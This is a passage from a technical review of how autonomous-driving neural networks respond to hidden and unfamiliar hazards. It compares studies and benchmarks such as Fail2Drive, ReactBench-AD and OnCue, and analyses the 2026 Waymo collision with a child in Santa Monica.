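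Luo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the VLAs' collision-free rates to anticipatory slowing. The evidence is indirect, because the test was open-loop and the expert had already slowed the car before the pedestrian appeared, so that slowing can't be credited to the network.

### High scores from barely moving

LAW had the best collision-free rate before training because it hardly moved. It planned to cover only 11% of the expert's distance even when there was no pedestrian. Training raised this to 87%, which lowered its collision-free rate, but its reactive braking became the best of the three networks.

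When the researchers trained ReCogDrive without the paired controls, in which nobody appeared, it learned to brake beside almost every parked vehicle. Its collision-free rate was 94.4%, compared with 75.1% for a version that had the same amount of training with the controls included. But its progress in the controls was only 22%, compared with 67% for that version.

The study's measure of unnecessary braking rose only from 0.3% to 5.0%, so it nearly missed this. It counts a plan only if its speed in the first half-second is more than 1 m/s below the expert's, so it can miss a plan that starts normally and stops a moment later. This also weakens the researchers' claim that unnecessary braking by the trained VLAs never exceeded 1.3%. ReCogDrive's final plans covered 73% of the expert's distance in the controls, down from 88% before training, so some of its improvement probably came from excessive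 caution. Excessive caution can't explain AutoVLA's improvement, because its plans covered more of the distance after training.

### When the networks control the car

In the closed-loop test, each network drove through 163 of the pairs. It received new images every half-second, and the simulator carried out only the first half-second of each plan. A passage counted as safe if the network got past the pedestrian's path without hitting anything or leaving the route.

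| Network | Measure | Before extra training | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Hit the pedestrian | 35.6% | 74.9% | 12.3% |
| AutoVLA | Safe passage | 59.5% | 22.7% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Hit the pedestrian | 43.6% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| ReCogDrive | Safe passage | 15.3% | 42.9% | 85.9% |
| LAW | Hit the pedestrian | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| LAW | Safe passage | 0% | 22.7% | 42.3% |

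The training that more than doubled AutoVLA's open-loop score also doubled its collisions when it drove in the simulator. One possible reason is that AutoVLA learned to continue slowing but not to start. Another is that it kept planning to slow a second later. Such plans would look good in an open-loop test but would never slow the car, because the simulator discards the later part of each plan. Luo and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

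A version of DAgger, the method in which the network drives and an expert corrects it, fixed much of the problem. After two rounds, AutoVLA's collisions fell well below their original level. It still hit the pedestrian in about one run in eight, although the expert had passed safely in all of these scenes.

### Five trials on a track

The researchers then put ReCogDrive in a full-size electric van, without further training on real roads. In an empty car park, they used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. A trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver didn't have to brake to prevent a collision.

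| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages | Median speed when the dummy appeared | Median time left to reach its path | Median lowest speed in trials without the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s | 1.9 s | 3.62 m/s |
| After open-loop training | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s | 3.6 s | 3.91 m/s |
| After closed-loop training | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s | 1.9 s | 3.38 m/s |

The increase from one safe passage to four is encouraging, but five trials are too few to rule out chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.21. This means a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five if training had made no difference. No version brought the van to a complete stop.

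Luo and colleagues consider the lower speed after open-loop training consistent with anticipatory slowing. However, in trials without the dummy, the same version's median lowest speed was 3.91 m/s, higher than its speed when the dummy appeared in the other trials. The parked vehicle was present in both sets of trials, so slowing for the vehicle alone can't explain the difference. The difference may reflect variation between runs, or the network may have responded to some early sign of the dummy or the people pulling it.

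The dummy also seems to have appeared further away in these trials. Multiplying the median speeds by the median times gives about 10 metres after open-loop training, compared with 7.6 metres before it. Pulling the rope slightly earlier could cause this, and so could a slower approach if the dummy started moving when the van reached a fixed point.

The version with closed-loop training did best in simulation but much less well in the van. The researchers suggest that this training improved the first half-second of each plan but made the rest worse. ReCogDrive took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan in the van, so the later part of each plan probably mattered more there than in the simulator.

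### Habit or inference

Wang and colleagues, whose risk-limited controller was described earlier, argue that networks struggle with hidden hazards because they can't learn to connect a dangerous object with a safe action when the object isn't visible. The VLAs' improvement suggests that this problem is less serious than it seems, because a network can learn to slow for the parked vehicle, which is visible. But a network that does so hasn't necessarily inferred that someone could be behind the vehicle.

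The training gave the networks little reason to make that inference. Every inserted vehicle was at least as tall as the pedestrian and stood near the kerb with a clear path for someone to walk out, and the expert slowed to 9 mph beside all of them. The earlier invented calculation recommended a similar speed, 8 mph, when a ball had rolled out, but 28 mph without the ball.

The networks' training data also included parked vehicles in the ordinary nuScenes recordings, where the human drivers chose their own speeds. The networks might therefore have learned to slow only for vehicles that looked inserted. ReCogDrive's anticipatory-slowing score rose from 29.7% to 63.1% in simulation, but only from 32.0% to 36.9% on real images from the track. The smaller rise on the track is consistent with ReCogDrive having partly learned to recognise inserted vehicles, though the unfamiliar site could also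 explain it.

The paired controls test whether the car drives on when no pedestrian comes out. They can't show whether it slows before a hidden pedestrian appears, because both scenes in a pair look identical until then.

A better test would combine two comparisons suggested earlier, a van with an empty flat trailer and a ball with a crumpled paper bag. Researchers could then vary independently whether the parked vehicle could hide a person and whether there is a clue that someone is there. Nobody would ever appear, so every change in speed would come before a hazard was visible. The three columns on the right show what different kinds of network should do:

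| Scene | Habit of slowing beside parked vehicles | Uses the layout only | Uses the layout and the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van, paper bag | Slows | Slows slightly | Slows slightly |
| Van, ball | Slows by the same amount | Slows slightly | Slows sharply |
| Trailer, paper bag | Slows by the same amount | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed |
| Trailer, ball | Slows by the same amount | Keeps its speed | Slows, but less than for the van and ball |

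Let *s* be the average reduction in speed in each kind of scene. Then

layout effect = *s*(van, bag) − *s*(trailer, bag)

clue effect = *s*(van, ball) − *s*(van, bag)

A network with only a habit about parked vehicles would show neither effect. A network with a separate habit of slowing for balls would show a clue effect, but it would be just as large beside the trailer as beside the van. If a network infers a hidden child, the ball should matter more beside the van, because the network can see that no child is close behind the trailer.

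The test would also need a scene with something tall but mostly open, such as an empty car transporter, because a network could produce a layout effect by slowing for anything tall. Researchers should also repeat the test with a less familiar clue than a ball, such as a windblown hat, which its owner may chase into the road. The paper bag could still serve as the control.

None of these objects should appear in the extra training. The networks should also control the car, because AutoVLA's results show that open-loop plans can be misleading. Luo and colleagues already have most of the tools, since their method lets them choose which objects to insert.

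### Limiting what the expert knows

Most simulator experts, unlike the one Luo and colleagues wrote, react to people the network can't see. In *LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much it helps to restrict the expert to more observable information. They trained the same network on two datasets of the same size and covering the same places, one from an ordinary privileged expert and one from the restricted expert.

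They scored driving in the CARLA simulator as

driving score = share of the route completed × penalty factor

The penalty factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. The driving score is out of 100.

| Test | Routes | Ordinary expert | Restricted expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 | 36 routes of about 2 km | 22.5 | 34.1 |
| Bench2Drive | 220 routes of about 150 m | 83.6 | 84.9 |

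The larger gain on Longest6 v2 may come partly from its longer routes, where a car has more chances to make mistakes and the penalties multiply. Each score is an average over three separately trained networks. On Longest6 v2, the scores of networks trained on the ordinary expert varied by about 4 points, so the 11.5-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

We can't tell how much of the gain came from hiding people from the expert, because Nguyen and colleagues also made the expert more cautious, including when turning across oncoming traffic. None of the changes makes it slow down beside a parked van that might hide someone, so the higher scores are not evidence of anticipation.

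### Trial and error at blind junctions

Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used trial and error instead of demonstrations to train networks to turn left across two lanes when something blocked the view of the traffic. One network could only wait or go. Another could also creep forward, and it learned to do so until it could see. The results below are for an occluder 60 metres long:

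| Method | Collisions | Successful turns | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that can wait or go | 36.7% | 57.2% | 21.3 s |
| Network that can also creep forward | 7.1% | 92.9% | 16.0 s |
| Hand-written rule with creeping | 0% | 83.1% | 28.9 s |

The rule never crashed but often ran out of time. The network was faster and succeeded more often, but it crashed in 1 of every 14 turns. The researchers had made the test harder by preventing the other cars from braking. The reward also gave the network little reason to be safer. It deducted 10 points for a collision and 0.01 for each 0.2 seconds, which made a collision only as bad as 200 seconds of delay.

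The network also had help that a camera-based system would not have. The researchers gave it a map marked with the squares it couldn't see and provided creeping forward as a ready-made action, though it still had to learn when creeping was useful.

Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a driving network with penalties for dangerous situations as well as collisions. Their program assumes that a vehicle is just out of sight in each crossing lane, travelling at the speed limit. The car loses reward if it could neither stop before that vehicle's path nor get across first, so the network can learn that it is going too fast without crashing. In simulation, it was safer than a network penalised only for collisions and less hesitant than a rule-based planner.

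Networks that learn from camera images can also learn caution from the reward. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, trained networks on a fixed set of simulated drives. A separate program checked each image for three signs of danger: a pedestrian, a crossing partly hidden by vehicles, and a pedestrian who had just disappeared from view. If the combined risk was high enough, the network received no reward for speed.

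A driver has reason to expect someone at the partly hidden crossing and to remember the pedestrian who has vanished from view. The researchers decided in advance that both were signs of danger. A network trained this way can learn how to respond to a hidden crossing, but it hasn't learned on its own that the crossing matters.

*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a simulated crossing that could help separate the two abilities. In one version, the pedestrian is briefly visible before a parked vehicle hides her, and in the other, she is not visible until she suddenly crosses. A network that can only remember pedestrians it has already detected should slow in the first version but not in the second.

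### Controlling when the hazard appears

A network can hit a hidden pedestrian because it failed to slow in advance or because it reacted badly once she appeared. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish these cases. Its program inserts hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded Waymo traffic and controls when each becomes visible and when it would reach the car's path.

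A second program then tries up to 1,316 combinations of steering, braking and accelerating. If the car can avoid the collision by starting one of them after the hazard becomes visible, the researchers call the test "Reactive". If it can avoid the collision only by seeing through the occluder and starting earlier, they call the test "Anticipatory".

Ma and colleagues found 56 tests in which a rule-based planner crashed when objects blocked its view but not when it could see through them. In 35 of these, it could still have avoided the collision after the hazard appeared, so a collision that happens only when the view is blocked isn't necessarily a failure to anticipate.

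When the researchers regenerated the tests with a car driving 20% slower, about half of the Anticipatory tests with pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive, meaning the car could avoid the collision by reacting after the hazard appeared.

The table shows results for the 61 Anticipatory tests with pedestrians. The first three planners follow hand-written rules. LatentDriver is a neural network that receives the positions of road users rather than camera images.

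| Planner | Collisions | Safe responses | Median distance covered in 4 s without the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to visible road users | 100% | 0% | 40.9 m |
| Same planner, driving more slowly | 11.6% | 6.1% | 23.9 m |
| Same planner, with imagined hidden hazards | 23.7% | 9.9% | 17.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 7.4% | 45.6 m |

LatentDriver crashed in about three-quarters of the tests, so it showed little useful anticipation. Driving slowly everywhere avoided more collisions than imagining hidden hazards did, and let the car travel further. The rates of safe responses are low partly because a run doesn't count as a success if the pedestrian never starts walking, and some pedestrians start only when the car approaches in a certain way.

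LatentDriver's collision rate was the same when occluders didn't block its view. The researchers think some hazards were outside the area its input covers, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that it fails to respond to visible hazards.

The tests also varied the time between a hazard's appearance and the possible collision. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed hit cyclists in 59.1% of tests with one second to respond and in 5.5% with three seconds, but LatentDriver crashed more often when it had more time. In 29 cyclist scenes, LatentDriver avoided the collision with one second but not with three, and it typically didn't brake at all in the three-second version. It probably avoided the one-second collisions by getting past before the cyclist arrived.

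Ma and colleagues then trained LatentDriver on the safe manoeuvres their program had found. Its collision rate in the Reactive tests was 23.7%, compared with 78.4% after the same amount of training on ordinary recordings alone. It also drove more slowly, covering 58 metres in eight seconds without a hazard rather than 71. But in tests where it travelled at least as far as the version trained on recordings alone, collisions still fell from 77.1% to 42.0%, so slower driving explains only part of the gain. A car can pass every Reactive test by responding after the hazard appears, so these results are evidence of better reactions rather than of anticipation.

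## Whether driving networks cope with situations absent from training

Driving networks often fail when a new situation calls for an action that their training rarely or never showed. When researchers altered simulated routes in unfamiliar ways, the success rates of seven networks fell by 22.8% on average. When other researchers added a pedestrian or a stopped car to real images, 62% of plans were unsafe even in the best result. Nearly all of these hazards were visible, so the results are only indirect evidence about hidden ones. Brief extra training corrected much of one network's failure, and the improvement partly carried over to objects absent from that training.

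### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out that the usual benchmarks in the CARLA simulator test networks on the types of scenario used to train them, with the same few models of cars, cones and pedestrians, so a network can score well by memorising that a construction sign means a lane change.

Benchmarks made from recorded traffic also contain few cases of a car heading straight for a stationary object, because human drivers seldom end up in that position. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the chip maker NVIDIA. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the network's plans ran into it. Most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, which the network's car could pass without braking. In simulated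 scenes with an obstacle in the lane itself, 58.1% of plans ran into it.

The scores can also be insensitive to the hazard. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from real nuScenes images and recalculated the planning error described earlier. The error changed by at most 7 centimetres for any of six networks, so it could not show whether a network had used the pedestrian. On another benchmark, AutoVLA ranked first of the six across 783 scenes but fifth on the 246 that had a pedestrian near the car's path.

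Paired controls address both problems. For a whole drive, researchers can calculate

generalisation gap = (score on changed route − score on familiar route) / score on familiar route

For a single plan, they can calculate

effect of seeing the hazard = safety of the plan made with it visible − safety of the plan made without it

They judge both plans in the scene that contains the hazard. The second plan shows what the car would have done if it had ignored the hazard, so a network gets no credit for a plan that would have avoided the hazard anyway.

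### One change to a familiar route

Fail2Drive has 200 short routes in 100 pairs, with 17 new classes of scenario, and the networks control the car throughout. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the driving score, described earlier, with the success rate:

harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

The result is low if either number is low. Across the seven networks it fell by 16.3% on average, less than the success rate alone. The table shows the average change for the four networks that did best on the familiar routes:

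| What the changed route tests | Example | Change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| A manoeuvre rarely or never shown in training | Stopping and waiting at a blocked road | −53.6% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | A car parked at an odd angle | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something unfamiliar | An animal in place of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | Roadworks outside the car's lane | −4.4% |

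The networks' slowing carried over fairly well to new situations, although two of the networks were better at detecting deer and zebras, which stand on long legs as people do, than pigs and crocodiles. Steering around obstacles carried over badly. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object, scored 100 at a standard construction site but 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign blocking the lane. This looks like the causal confusion described earlier, since the blocked lane had always come with cones in training.

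The score of SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model (VLM), fell by 23.1%, more than the scores of two strong networks without a VLM. Pretraining on language and images didn't prevent the drop, but the comparison doesn't show that such pretraining is useless, because SimLingo has only one front camera, while the other two have either six cameras or a lidar. Orion, which also contains a language model, fell by only 7.7%, but its score started much lower and had less room to fall.

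A rule-based program's performance fell by only 1.7%. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the program to handle the new scenarios and given it facts that the sensors can't supply, so the result is no evidence that rules generalise better. It does show that the routes are solvable.

### Blocked roads and painted walls

In one test, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until they disappear. The training data contained only obstacles that a car could drive around. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, although it had the exact positions of the obstacles. The harmonic mean of TransFuser++, which has a lidar, fell by 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive at full speed.

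Another test places a wall across the road. In four of the five versions, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it is plain brick. Scores fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo followed the road in one photograph and identified a car in the picture. Relying on a camera might explain this mistake, but TransFuser++ also failed, although its lidar measures a solid surface whatever picture is on it.

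The percentages for these two tests overstate the effect of novelty. The familiar route in each pair is an empty road, so part of the fall comes from adding a difficult task, whether or not it is new. A better control would be a kind of blockage the network had already learned to wait for. The same problem affects a test in which people walk along the lane ahead of the car, because the comparison route had nobody on it. SimLingo hit the pedestrians in 87% of runs, and its written commentary often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

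### Adding people to real images and removing them

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) instead added hazards to real images. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a standard collection of recorded driving, and 1,045 scenes from NVIDIA's recordings. Each object blocked the path the car took in the recording, at a point 0.5 to 2 seconds ahead.

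They tested four VLAs and two "world-action models", which build on video generators rather than language models. A plan counted as safe if it caused no collision and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stayed on the road. The table shows the share of safe plans when the car was 2 seconds from the object, which was the easiest condition:

| Network | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
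|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 38% | 38% | 27% |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 36% | 18% | 27% |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The task was not physically hard. A car moving at a steady speed *v* that would reach an object in *τ* seconds has a distance of *v*·*τ* in which to stop, so it needs a deceleration of

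*a* = *v*² / (2*vτ*) = *v* / (2*τ*)

The fastest cars in the test travelled at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), so with 2 seconds left they had to brake at about 2.8 m/s² to stop in time, roughly a third of what a car can manage on a dry road. When the Alpamayo networks failed to avoid the object, they reduced their speed at impact by up to 10 km/h. The other four networks reduced theirs by less than 2 km/h.

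Training for a better benchmark score may weaken these reactions. ReCogDrive's NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 to 90.8 over its three training stages. Over the same stages, at speeds below 20 km/h, the benefit of seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 to 4.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The first fall is hard to interpret because the second stage also replaced the part of the model that produces the plan.

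Yang and colleagues edited real scenes to remove a pedestrian and checked whether the plan changed, replaying many scenes with the car's reported speed set to 4 or 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of her. Including her in the scene led to avoidance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). To count as avoidance, the plan had to move by at least half a metre on average over 2.5 seconds and gain at least half a metre of clearance. The movement threshold is lenient, since constant braking at about 0.5 m/s² would meet it, but it could exclude a plan that brakes hard near the end. Changing the reported speed may also have impaired networks that receive several past images, because most of the recorded cars were standing still. But the result was no better at the recorded speeds, with one avoidance in 53 cases.

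In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing program to insert hazards such as emerging pedestrians, blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces into nuScenes images. They kept 3,181 pairs of original and edited versions, made from at most 850 scenes. Seven planners drove into the hazard area in 78% to 92% of the edited versions.

Both studies found that networks rarely avoid the hazard, but they differ on how much the plans change. Luo, Sun and colleagues report average shifts of 1.25 to 2.20 metres, while Yang and colleagues found a median change in planned distance of at most 8 centimetres. The results may differ because a few large shifts can raise an average without affecting a median, and because a collapsed road changes an image more than one missing pedestrian does. Some planners may also have reacted to traces of the editing. Yang and colleagues found that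 darkening the image, an irrelevant change, moved every network's plans further than removing the pedestrian did. Three of the networks planned to go 12% to 37% faster in the darkened images, whereas a careful driver might slow down.

### Stating the hazard and driving on

Both Alpamayo networks write out their reasoning before producing a plan. When Theodoridis and colleagues added a pedestrian, the reasoning changed in the vast majority of cases to mention the pedestrian and include an instruction to slow down or stop, but most of the plans still hit the pedestrian. With stationary cars, the reasoning itself was often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in only 24%.

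One explanation is that the written reasoning has no effect on the plan. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study that trained separate networks with and without reasoning and reached roughly this conclusion. They note that that comparison doesn't show what happens when the reasoning changes within one fixed network.

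Theodoridis and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text with an instruction to stop immediately, which raised its collision-free rate by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object. The model still collided in more than half of the scenes. The same instruction improved Alpamayo 2's rate by at most 2.6 points.

Cercola and colleagues tested three reasons why Alpamayo 1.5 might fail to brake for an obstacle: it has no internal representation of the obstacle, it can't produce a braking plan, or the obstacle has too little influence on the plan. They ruled out the first by training a simple classifier on the network's visual representation. The classifier distinguished scenes with an obstacle from otherwise identical empty ones almost perfectly. They then removed one input at a time. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed the planned distance about ten times as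 much as blanking the cameras did. In a separate test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of the network's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. This reliance on recent speed over visual evidence resembles the copycat problem described earlier.

### Recordings of real rare events

Edited images may not capture how real emergencies look. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Waymo collection of rare events mentioned earlier, which has 4,021 segments. In a check on 6.4 million miles of driving, a program picked out 0.1% as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. The events include a flock of birds on the road and a scooter falling over. *HERMES* (2026), which adds labels to the collection, also lists occlusions among the events.

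Because several responses to such an event can be reasonable, experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10, and a network scores well if its plan is close to a highly rated one. This is fairer than comparing the plan with a single driver's path. But about half of the segments are for training, and the same 11 categories of event cover the whole collection. A high score may therefore show that a network handles rare events of a familiar type, although some cities appear only in the test. The recordings also have no matching versions without the event, so they can't show what the network responded to.

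Cercola and colleagues intervened on 120 real recordings of unusual events, which NVIDIA had flagged for features such as roadworks, dense crowds of pedestrians or odd behaviour by other vehicles. The record of recent speed still affected Alpamayo 1.5's planned distance about 12 times as much as the cameras did. The network therefore relies on its own past speed in unusual situations as well as on uneventful roads, where this would do little harm.

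### How far a repair carries over

Theodoridis and colleagues tried to teach ReCogDrive to brake. Reinforcement learning looked unpromising, because it can strengthen only behaviour that the network already produces sometimes. Even when they sampled 32 plans per scene, only 1.3% of scenes yielded a safe plan that the training would have reinforced. So they wrote demonstrations in which the car follows its original path but slows at

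*a* = min(*v*₀² / (2Δ*s*), 8 m/s²)

where *v*₀ is its initial speed and Δ*s* is the distance to a point 1 metre before the object. A third of the training examples showed such braking. Another third contained the same objects placed safely off the path, so that the network couldn't learn to brake for any sign of editing, and the rest were ordinary driving. Training took only 276 steps and changed only the part of the network that produces the plan.

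| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and cars, as in training | Gain in safe plans from seeing the object | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Standing animals, absent from the extra training | Gain in safe plans from seeing the object | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Real stationary vehicles, unedited images | Safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary NAVSIM driving | Benchmark score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

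About two-thirds of the gain carried over to animals. In the original scenes, the network's plans were at least 20% shorter than before in only 0.9% of cases, so the gain didn't come from driving overcautiously everywhere, as LAW did in the pedestrian tests described earlier.

For the real vehicles, the researchers changed only the speed reported to the network, so that a car near a stationary vehicle appeared to be approaching it. Because the images were unedited, traces of editing can't explain the result. The result also suggests that the unchanged VLM inside ReCogDrive already supplied the information needed to tell that the path was blocked.

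Still, the animals stood where the pedestrians had stood, and the correct response was the same. The network learned something more general than "brake for these pedestrians and cars", but the test didn't require a new manoeuvre, such as waiting at a blocked road.

Cercola and colleagues repaired Alpamayo 1.5 without any training. The network forms a plan by adjusting a random path in small steps, and they added a push at each step away from the obstacle:

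new path = old path + network's adjustment − *η* × gradient of *E*

Here *E* is large for paths that enter the obstacle's area, and *η* sets the strength of the push. When the push used the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. At new locations, when a small program estimated the position from the network's own visual representation, the share fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. This is strong evidence that the network could both represent the obstacle and brake for it. But engineers supplied the rule connecting the representation to the braking, much as they do for the planners that calculate a safe speed.

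### Objections to the tests

CARLA's graphics are only roughly realistic, so a network might ignore an inserted pedestrian because she looks fake. Theodoridis and colleagues checked this with a standard object detector, which found 99.3% of the inserted objects. They also tested three networks on the real stationary vehicles. With 1.5 seconds left, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough. Unconvincing images therefore can't be the main reason for these failures.

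Another objection is that the tests on edited images were open-loop, so they would miss a network that planned to brake too gently but braked harder half a second later. Cercola and colleagues let Alpamayo 1.5 drive through simulations rebuilt from real recordings, in which the vehicle ahead either kept moving or stopped. In 24 scenes the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle, and in 13 of those it hit the vehicle. It never hit a vehicle ahead that kept moving. Replanning didn't prevent these collisions, though it might help other networks.

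The networks tested are also research models, and companies train theirs on far more driving. More data may help, but it didn't always help here. Alpamayo 2 was safe half as often as Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, though NVIDIA trained it on about 115,000 hours of driving rather than 80,000. Commercial cars may also have separate safety checks like Waymo's. The results show that networks with good benchmark scores can have these faults, but not how common the faults are in cars that carry passengers.

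### From visible hazards to hidden ones

A network that fails to brake for a visible pedestrian may still slow beside a parked van. As the previous section described, AutoVLA learned to slow for possible hidden pedestrians much better than it learned to brake for visible ones. In one class of Fail2Drive scenarios, a pedestrian comes out from behind an unfamiliar object, which tests whether networks anticipate pedestrians only behind the objects used in training. Gerstenecker and colleagues give no separate score for this class, and a car could pass by braking only after the pedestrian appears.

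The plan's strong dependence on past speed is the more relevant finding, because anticipatory slowing has to begin while the car is moving steadily. If a visible obstacle has too little influence to overcome that dependence, a ball at the roadside will probably have less, unless the network was specifically trained to slow for it.

Theodoridis and colleagues are more optimistic about rare situations in general. They argue that endless situations call for only a few behaviours, so developers can teach emergency braking directly and rely on the network to recognise when to use it. This works best when the situations share a visible feature, as they did for ReCogDrive, which learned to brake only for things blocking its path. Hidden hazards share no such feature. A car that brakes for anything in its path would stop for a ball or a paper bag directly ahead, but it could drive on at full speed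 once the ball had rolled clear, just as the child came after it.

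## What the record on public roads shows

Waymo's driverless cars appear to injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but their crash record can't show whether the cars anticipate hidden hazards. In the best-documented collision involving a hidden child, near a school in January 2026, a Waymo car braked hard for a girl who had run out from behind an SUV, but still hit her at low speed. A simple calculation suggests the car would have stopped in time if it had been travelling about 1 mph slower.

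### The collision in Santa Monica

The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US. It draws on video from a school camera and the car.

On 23 January 2026, the Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. At about 8:30 a.m., a nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went round the front of the vehicle she had left and quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car had to pass the Suburban before it reached the gap, so the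 Suburban probably hid her until she came out.

A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a Santa Monica elementary school braked, but the area near its right headlight hit a child. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The fire department evaluated and released her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

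Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB also gives the 17 mph figure but has not published an impact speed.

There were plenty of clues that a child might appear. It was 8:30, when parents drop off their children, and the car had just stopped at the school. When NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation five days later, it noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA also describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas NTSB places it in the queue for the stop sign, but a line of cars beside a school at that hour is a good reason to expect a child in either case.

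NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the children present, and whether it kept to the speed limits. These questions are about anticipation as well as braking. Neither NHTSA nor NTSB appears to have announced a conclusion. NTSB's findings are still preliminary, and *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November in Claims Journal, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision without giving an outcome.

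### The driver in Waymo's comparison

Waymo also claims that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The company's statement doesn't name the model, but the description fits one called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how Waymo uses NIEON to judge its software in emergencies that another road user starts. Together with a survey, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), their account gives the main steps:

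1. Another road user does something surprising.
2. The model driver responds after a delay. The delay depends on how the surprise unfolds, so it isn't one fixed number for every emergency.
3. The model driver brakes. The deceleration builds up at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum.
4. The researchers also calculate what would happen if the driver swerved left or right, and keep the best of the three outcomes.

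The NIEON model driver is a demanding standard for reactions. Kusano and colleagues point out that a real driver has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing which will turn out best. They also say that nobody drives like NIEON all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. If Waymo's car did brake sooner than NIEON, it reacted very well.

But the comparison begins when the child appears, so the result depends heavily on the approach speed. Waymo's statement doesn't give the model driver's approach speed. It must have been more than 14 mph, since braking only slows a car. The phrase "in this same situation" suggests it was also 17 mph.

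We can estimate how much later the model driver braked. Suppose both cars approach at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), brake at a constant 8 m/s² and reach the child at the same point on the road. Waymo's car needs 3.2 metres to slow to 6 mph. The model driver needs 1.2 metres to slow to 14 mph, so it starts braking 2.0 metres further along the road, which is a delay of 0.26 seconds at 17 mph.

The table gives estimated impact speeds for other approach speeds under the same assumptions. The figures are illustrative, because real braking takes time to build up and Waymo hasn't published the car's deceleration.

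| Approach speed | Brakes at the same point as Waymo's car | Brakes 0.26 seconds after that point |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | Just under 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 2 mph |

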